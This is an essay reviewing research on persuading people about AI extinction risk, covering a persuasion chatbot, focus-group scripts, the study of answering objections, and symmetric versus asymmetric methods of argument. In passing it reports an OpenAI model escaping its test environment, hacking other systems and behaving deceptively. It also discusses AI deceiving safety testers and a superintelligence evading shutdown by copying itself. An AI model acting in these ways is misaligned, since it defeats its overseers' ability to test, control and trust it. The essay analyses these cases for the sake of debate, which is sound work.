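A chatbot could respond to each person's own objection. Mikhail Samin's *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025) describes one that asks people why they doubt that AI could kill everyone and then argues with them. After a message, users are asked to rate how helpful the reply was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46, with 10 as the highest score.

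A 5 is hard to interpret here because the low end of the scale measures helpfulness and the high end measures persuasion, and a user might find an answer useful but still disagree with it. One person gave a zero because they were already convinced. In the discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, Samin adds that most of the zeros seemed to come from such people, and that users who arrived through advertisements gave higher ratings on average. But people who found the chatbot annoying may have left without rating it. Asking users the same open question before and after the conversation, as one reader suggested, would be a better measure, especially with a control group.

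Another reader told the chatbot that building advanced AI was like playing Russian roulette with five of six chambers loaded, and that humanity should stop. The chatbot kept trying to convince him that all six were loaded. He already supported stopping, so more argument could only make him more certain of disaster, and nobody knows that disaster is certain. A rating scale that rewards changed minds would score that added certainty as a success.

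Samin says he worked hard to make the chatbot use only valid arguments. He declined to publish its instructions because others could adapt them to argue dishonestly. Readers worried that a similar system could persuade people of almost anything, and one asked whether AI would do better at arguing that the risk is small. That would be worth testing, because if the same method persuades people equally well in both directions, its success is little evidence of who is right.

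### Replacing a warning with an incident

The most recent of these studies, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), tested something close to a rebuttal. In two rounds of focus groups in the summer of 2026, American conservatives and liberals registered their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

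The August script acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, then described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that warnings about future dangers no longer struck people as fearmongering.

The August script therefore raised an objection and answered it with evidence. But it also dropped the company leaders and changed at least one other argument, so we can't tell which change mattered. If the incident was what persuaded people, the script might have worked just as well without mentioning science fiction. Engagious found that the August participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood. Ecker and colleagues worried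 that a rebuttal might reinforce an unhelpful frame in this way. The participants in these groups seem to have used the films as a familiar reference point rather than a reason to dismiss the danger.

The participants also heard an opposing script, but it promised rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, and Engagious considered many of its arguments weak. Listeners alarmed by the incident never heard a sceptic like Fortnow explain why he draws a different conclusion from such behaviour. A careful speaker would acknowledge that the incident is good evidence that an AI system can get around its restrictions, but weaker evidence about extinction.

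Still, the result fits what the sceptical forecasters said in 2023, that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would. The AI Impacts polls also suggest this, since the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates. But that argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, and a reader suggested that people with higher estimates moved towards it. The researcher has reason to try concrete evidence before appealing to authority, particularly with an audience that distrusts AI companies.

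### The comparison that is missing

The table shows which studies included objections and answers.

| Study | Design | Audience | Objections present? | Answers present? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, first poll | Before and after | 40 Americans | Yes | No | 7 people up, 21 down |
| AI Impacts, main poll | Before and after | 500 Americans | No | No | 20% up, 15% down |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after, no control group | 89 people at a talk | Yes | Yes | Average up 6 points |
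| Munk Debates | Votes before and after | Debate audience | Yes | Some | Agreement down from 67% to 64% |
| Karger and colleagues | Four-month tournament | Specialists and superforecasters | Yes | Yes | Little change on either side |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Eight-week discussion | 11 sceptics, 11 worried participants | Yes | Yes | Medians from 0.10% to 0.12% and from 25% to 20% |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Randomly assigned readings | 111 AI experts | Yes, as statements to rate | Not varied | No significant change |
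| Rethink Priorities | Survey of reasons | 342 Americans who disagreed | Yes, their own | No | 36% put other problems first |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Randomly assigned headlines | 10,800 people | No | No | No distraction from present harms |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Choices between messages | 1,063 Americans | No | No | Existential risk ranked last |
| Samin | User ratings | 24 ratings | Yes, their own | Yes | Median rating of 5 |
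| Engagious | Two rounds of focus groups | Conservatives and liberals | Second round only | Second round only | Second script reportedly more persuasive |

No study in the table randomly assigned people to hear the same objections with or without answers, and there seems to be no such experiment on AI risk elsewhere. A reader of the AI Impacts post proposed most of this design, suggesting that a response follow each counterargument. The reader hoped this would cancel the effect of merely seeing a counterargument while leaving people with a richer understanding of the argument.

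To run this experiment, the pollsters would randomly assign people to read an argument alone, with counterarguments, or with counterarguments and answers to them. They would need far more than 40 people. If answering objections about AI risk helps as much as it does on average elsewhere (an *r* of about 0.08), they would need roughly 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first and third groups. They should also ask everyone to summarise both sides' arguments, as the forecasters did, to measure understanding as well as agreement.

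## Where does evidence about falsehoods stop applying to objections about AI risk?

Suppose pollsters ran that experiment and found that answers to the counterarguments left people as worried about AI as if they had never seen the counterarguments. That would be a good result only if the counterarguments were wrong. Experimenters who correct vaccine myths rarely have to ask whether the myths are wrong, which suggests an argument against relying on their findings here:

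1. Experiments on corrections, refutation texts and prebunking count a message as a success if it moves people towards an answer that the experimenters already know.
2. Many objections to AI risk have no agreed answer.
3. So a method that succeeds in those experiments may not leave people better informed about AI risk.

Methods for correcting falsehoods may still persuade people when an objection could be sound. Suppose a rebuttal persuades 30 of every 100 listeners to drop an objection, whether or not it is sound. If the objection is false, all 30 are better off. But if an AI safety researcher rebuts many objections and is right about only 60% of them, then on average 18 of the 30 drop an unsound objection and 12 drop a sound one, for a net gain of 6. If she is right half the time, the net gain is zero, although she persuades just as many people.

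### Which objections have a known answer?

Premise 1 is true of most of these experiments, although experimenters can be wrong about the answer, as McGuire was about yearly chest X-rays. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad argue in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* that misinformation researchers have no reliable way of determining what is true and often rely on loose definitions. The premise doesn't cover research on two-sided messages, which mostly measures whether listeners moved towards the speaker's view. Those findings apply to both open and settled questions, but only as evidence about persuasion.

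Premise 2 is true of only some kinds of objection. It isn't true of misconceptions about what the other side claims, because anyone can check those by reading what the other side wrote. It is partly true of attacks on motives. A journalist can find out who pays a researcher, but it is much harder to show that the money changed her conclusions.

Evidence about falsehoods stops applying when an objection is a forecast, because forecasts can't be checked yet. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 experts and found that 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, even though 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. The evidence also doesn't apply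 to disputes about values, which, unlike forecasts, won't be settled by waiting.

One sentence can contain several kinds of objection. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Seth Baum (2018) discusses an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that he knew of no project to build an AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects). Pinker added that such a project would be "commercially dubious" and that the concept was "barely coherent". Baum accepts that Pinker may not have known of any projects, but calls the rest clearly false. Pinker was wrong about the projects, since a survey had found 45 of them, including one at Harvard, his own university. But his claim that AGI would be commercially dubious was a forecast, and Baum's evidence that the concept is coherent includes an academic journal and a professional society,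 both of which people can found around a muddled idea.

In *Misinformation Mistakes*, the philosopher Eric Winsberg criticises this habit of lumping together claims with very different support. If the researcher corrects Pinker on the number of projects, she can use the evidence about corrections, but she would need a separate argument for the rest.

Baum also applies the word "misinformation" to claims that nobody has shown to be false. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that an AI could learn to deceive its safety testers before they notice that it is dangerous, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects testers to notice first. At most one of them is right about any given system, so Baum says the other view would qualify as misinformation. He accepts that such disputes need more research, but until somebody does it, Bostrom's supporters and Goertzel's could each try to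 "correct" the other, using the same techniques and citing the same experiments.

### Three objections, premise by premise

A fair reply to an open objection has to identify which part of it is doubtful. Swoboda and colleagues make this easier in a March 2026 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology* by writing out three popular objections as premises and conclusions.

According to the *Argument from Human Frailty*, AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as recklessness, ignorance or malice. Since we already have other reasons to guard against those failings, the argument goes, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing human failings would reduce many serious risks, but they reply that we may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most, and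 that society can work on both. They also suspect that the first premise is trivial. If every harm from technology counts as the result of some human failing, the premise doesn't help us decide what to do.

According to the *Checkpoints for Intervention Argument*, people would have many chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They could decline to build it, keep control of its energy and chips, refuse it weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues, like campaigners who want a pause in AI development, take seriously the decision about whether to build it. But they doubt that people would recognise the danger in time or cooperate to avoid it, and note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. One of the paper's seven authors works for that institute.

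They think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence would, by definition, be far better than people at planning and persuasion, and could copy itself or hack into systems to get what it needs. That forecast is a reason for concern, but defining a system as smarter than people doesn't prove that it could defeat every safeguard they might build, so the researcher shouldn't present this reply as a correction.

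The *Distraction Argument* shows most clearly what a fair reply involves. Its premises are that talking about existential risk has four effects, and that if it does, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The table gives Swoboda and colleagues' main reply to each supposed effect, and a point the researcher should concede.

| Supposed effect | Reply | Concession |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth in funding | Nobody has shown that talk of extinction had no effect on investors |
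| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually while playing down risks | Lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms |
| Companies turn discussion towards future risks | Companies also respond to present harms, as Google did when its image generator produced biased pictures | Abstract talk of future systems could draw some attention away |
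| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | Legislators had already spent time on the bill he vetoed |

Swoboda and colleagues question the premise that these effects would amount to distraction. They argue that attention isn't a fixed quantity, and that worry about extinction may draw attention to other risks too. They concede there could be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does little good. So the two sides mainly disagree about how much distraction there is, which no one can measure from a few examples.

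The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts members of the public from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, headlines about catastrophe lowered people's ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the research counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The researcher should therefore concede that nobody knows whether talk of extinction distracts institutions.

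Even a complete answer to the factual question wouldn't settle the dispute. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely may accept some distraction to prevent it, while someone who thinks we should first help people already suffering harm may object to any distraction.

Critics sometimes assume their conclusion in the way they word an objection. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that contrasts "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "serious discussion about actual risks". This wording assumes that extinction is not an actual risk. A researcher can contest that assumption and still agree that present harms deserve serious discussion.

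### Sceptics and deniers

Schmid and Betsch distinguish sceptics, who follow the evidence, from deniers, who accept it only when it suits them. A sceptic and a denier can therefore hold the same view.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy distinguish denialists from sceptics mainly by what they conclude. A denialist dismisses the dangers of AI, while a sceptic accepts that there is some risk but doubts its extent. By these definitions, someone who studies the evidence carefully and decides that the risk is negligible is a denialist, but someone who has never looked at the evidence and supposes there is "probably a bit of risk" counts as a sceptic.

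Yampolskiy (2021) modelled his definition of AI risk denial on climate change denial, as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus. He supports the claim of consensus partly with open letters, but these show that many people want AI to be safe, not that they agree on how dangerous it is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, experts rated the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. If there is a consensus, it is among safety researchers, many of whom presumably chose the field because they were worried. Yampolskiy grants that "scepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet and nobody can test it.

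The distinction between falsehoods and objections matters most when an advocate exposes a critic's technique instead of answering the argument. Schmid and Betsch list techniques such as fake experts, selective evidence and impossible expectations. Suppose a critic says, "I'll worry when you show me a real system that evades its operators." The advocate could call this an impossible expectation, like demanding a vaccine that is 100% safe. But the demand is reasonable. In 2023, the sceptical forecasters said such evidence would change their estimates, and an OpenAI model has since escaped its test environment, which at least partly meets the demand.

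Schmid and Betsch wrote the denier's arguments themselves, so they knew the advocate's accusations were accurate. They didn't test what happens when an advocate accuses a critic who is reasoning honestly. The accusation might persuade listeners just as well, and they might then discount everything else the critic says, including the parts that are right.

People rebutting objections can also end up diagnosing critics instead of answering them. Yampolskiy sorts sceptics into groups such as "non-experts" and "wrong experts", by which he means AI researchers who don't specialise in safety. Together, these two groups cover almost everyone outside AI safety. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say that their survey will "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later take the better position that they can't say in good faith whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.

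Some critics do make plain errors, though, and some may argue in bad faith. Baum describes how the tobacco industry began spreading falsehoods in the 1950s to avoid regulation, and how fossil fuel and chemical companies followed. AI companies have similar incentives, although in 2018 he saw only hints that they were doing the same. If a company's internal documents contradicted its public assurances, the researcher would have good grounds to accuse it of bad faith, and the evidence about deniers would apply. She needs that kind of proof before accusing a critic, even one whose view is convenient for the industry.

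### Would the method work as well for the side that is wrong?

Often nobody can yet say who is right, but it may still be possible to choose methods that favour whoever is. Scott Alexander proposed a test for such methods in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. A "symmetric weapon" works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, so the best its users can hope for is "to win by coincidence". Violence is symmetric, and so is a moving documentary, since a tobacco company can also hire good film-makers. Careful debate is asymmetric because, under good conditions, the side that is right can produce better evidence.

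He also warns against treating vaccine denial as the model for all disagreement, since it is a rare case in which one side is obviously right.

The invented rebuttal that persuaded 30 listeners in 100, whether or not the objection was sound, was symmetric. If it persuaded 30 when the objection was unsound but only 15 when it was sound, a researcher who was right half the time would do some good:

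0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 more people per 100 helped than harmed

Prebunking does poorly on this test. McGuire's method could protect a belief in yearly chest X-rays as well as a belief in brushing your teeth. Whoever prebunks an argument chooses the weakened version of it, and a campaigner who is wrong can choose a feeble one as easily as one who is right. A general warning about "sceptics" does even worse, because sceptics can issue the same warning about "doomers". Prebunking would do better if the critic wrote the version that the researcher then answered, because a researcher who was wrong would find that harder.

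Two-sided argument does better, but only if listeners can tell a good answer from a bad one. The Army answered the objections it chose and persuaded many soldiers of a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Leaving out Russia did lower the programme's reputation, mostly among men who were counting on Russian help. So answering objections is probably more likely to lead an audience to the truth when the audience knows the subject, or when a critic is there to point out what the speaker missed.

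Attacks on motives fail because each side can usually find a motive to attack in the other, whichever of them is right. Yampolskiy argues that AI researchers and companies have a financial interest in denying the risk. Critics reply that companies exaggerate it to attract investment and that safety researchers do so to get funding.

The test also applies to institutions. In a summary of his paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum suggests creating "reputational costs" for people who spread misinformation about superintelligence. Any group with enough prestige can do that, even if it is mistaken. He also mentions legal action, citing the American case against the tobacco company Philip Morris. Legal action is harder for a mistaken group to use because a court has to examine evidence from both sides, but few forecasts about AI would be suitable for a trial.

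One objection to the test, which Alexander himself raised in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, is that an asymmetry can sometimes favour the wrong side. Argument may favour whichever case is easier to state. If the case for AI risk is true but takes several steps of theory to explain, and the mistaken reply fits into a sentence, a short debate could favour the reply. The reverse could also happen if a well-read campaigner argues with someone whose doubts are sound but hard to put into words.

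Another objection is that the test seems to condemn harmless things such as clear writing, which helps people who are wrong as much as people who are right. Nobody should write badly for that reason, and Alexander doesn't tell people to give up symmetric weapons, since their opponents will use them anyway. The test is more useful for interpreting success. If the researcher persuades a room with clear prose and a good anecdote, she has learned very little about whether she is right.

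It may also be hard to tell how symmetric a method is. Experimenters could test this with forecasts whose outcomes they know but the participants don't. Some advocates would use the method to argue for the right answer, and others would use it to argue for the wrong one. The more symmetric the method, the closer the two groups would come to persuading equally many people. This would still be indirect evidence about AI risk, because participants might judge claims about past elections or product launches better than claims about superintelligence.

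Adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and agree in advance to publish what it finds, should do well on the test. Nyhan and Reifler, who made the backfire effect famous, worked with Wood and Porter, who had failed to find it. According to Slate Star Codex, the four found that fact-checking generally didn't backfire, and all of them publicised the result. Neither pair could have known beforehand whose view the data would support.

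### Experts, long disputes and behaviour

Even when an objection has a known answer, the researcher's situation may also differ from the experiments. Most participants are students or online panel members who haven't thought much about the claim, whereas many of her critics are experts. In Vael Gates's 2022 interviews, machine learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to more philosophical writing. Experts also come up with their own replies. After reading a warning about advanced AI, one respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* objected that trends "cannot be used to predict the future". That is too strong, since a trend can be evidence without being proof, but nobody in the experiment was there to point this out. None of the self-described experts at Harvard became more worried, which is another reason not to assume that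 what persuades a lay audience will persuade specialists.

Most experiments also stop after one exchange, as the vaccine debates did. If the researcher answers Fortnow, he can reply the next day, and a reader she convinced may change their mind again. The benefit of her answer depends partly on whether it still convinces readers after his reply. A vague answer that impresses listeners in a short experiment could fail to persuade them in a dispute that lasts for years.

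Measuring the effect of a single exchange can also understate how well argument works. When Alexander published a case against voting for Donald Trump, several Trump supporters commented that it had shifted some of their views but not their decision. An experiment that measured only how they planned to vote would have missed that shift. Alexander thinks people change their minds through many such arguments, each moving them a little.

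A change in belief also may not lead to a change in behaviour. Schmid and Betsch measured people's intentions to get vaccinated and acknowledged that intentions don't always lead to action. The action was at least obvious in that case, but it is much less clear what someone should do after becoming more worried about AI. One machine learning researcher might join a company to work on safety, and another might leave the same company and campaign for a pause. Baum regards the groups that build AI, and the institutions that fund and regulate them, as among the most important audiences, while the importance of public opinion is uncertain. If so, a small change among a few hundred decision-makers could matter more than a large one in an online panel, but hardly any of the experiments measured what decision-makers do.

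### When the facts change

Objections to AI risk can become outdated quickly, especially if they depend on what AI can't do, whereas a vaccine myth that was false last year is usually still false today. An expert in the same survey, which came out in February 2025, wrote that large language models lacked the reasoning abilities "required to synthesise new knowledge". That objection no longer holds for mathematics. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

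The same expert also wrote that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. A proof in geometry doesn't refute that, just as winning at chess doesn't show that a program wants to win. The researcher can fairly say that AI has passed the limit and that one reason for doubting the danger is gone, but not that the expert's whole position has been refuted.

Warnings can become outdated too. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the model may have been a sensible precaution, and the concern was about misuse rather than extinction. But anyone who had corrected a sceptic by insisting that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release would have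 made a claim that soon looked wrong.

Lasting effects are less clearly good when the rebuttal is about AI, because people may remember an answer for longer than it stays true. When a refutation text about the seasons still works two weeks later, or a conversation about a conspiracy theory still works after two months, the facts haven't changed in the meantime. But if a researcher persuades a reader today that AI can't do some task, or that it soon will, the reader may still be repeating her answer after events have proved it wrong. The researcher should therefore date any claim about what AI can do, say what evidence would change her mind, and correct her old answers as readily as she corrects other people's.
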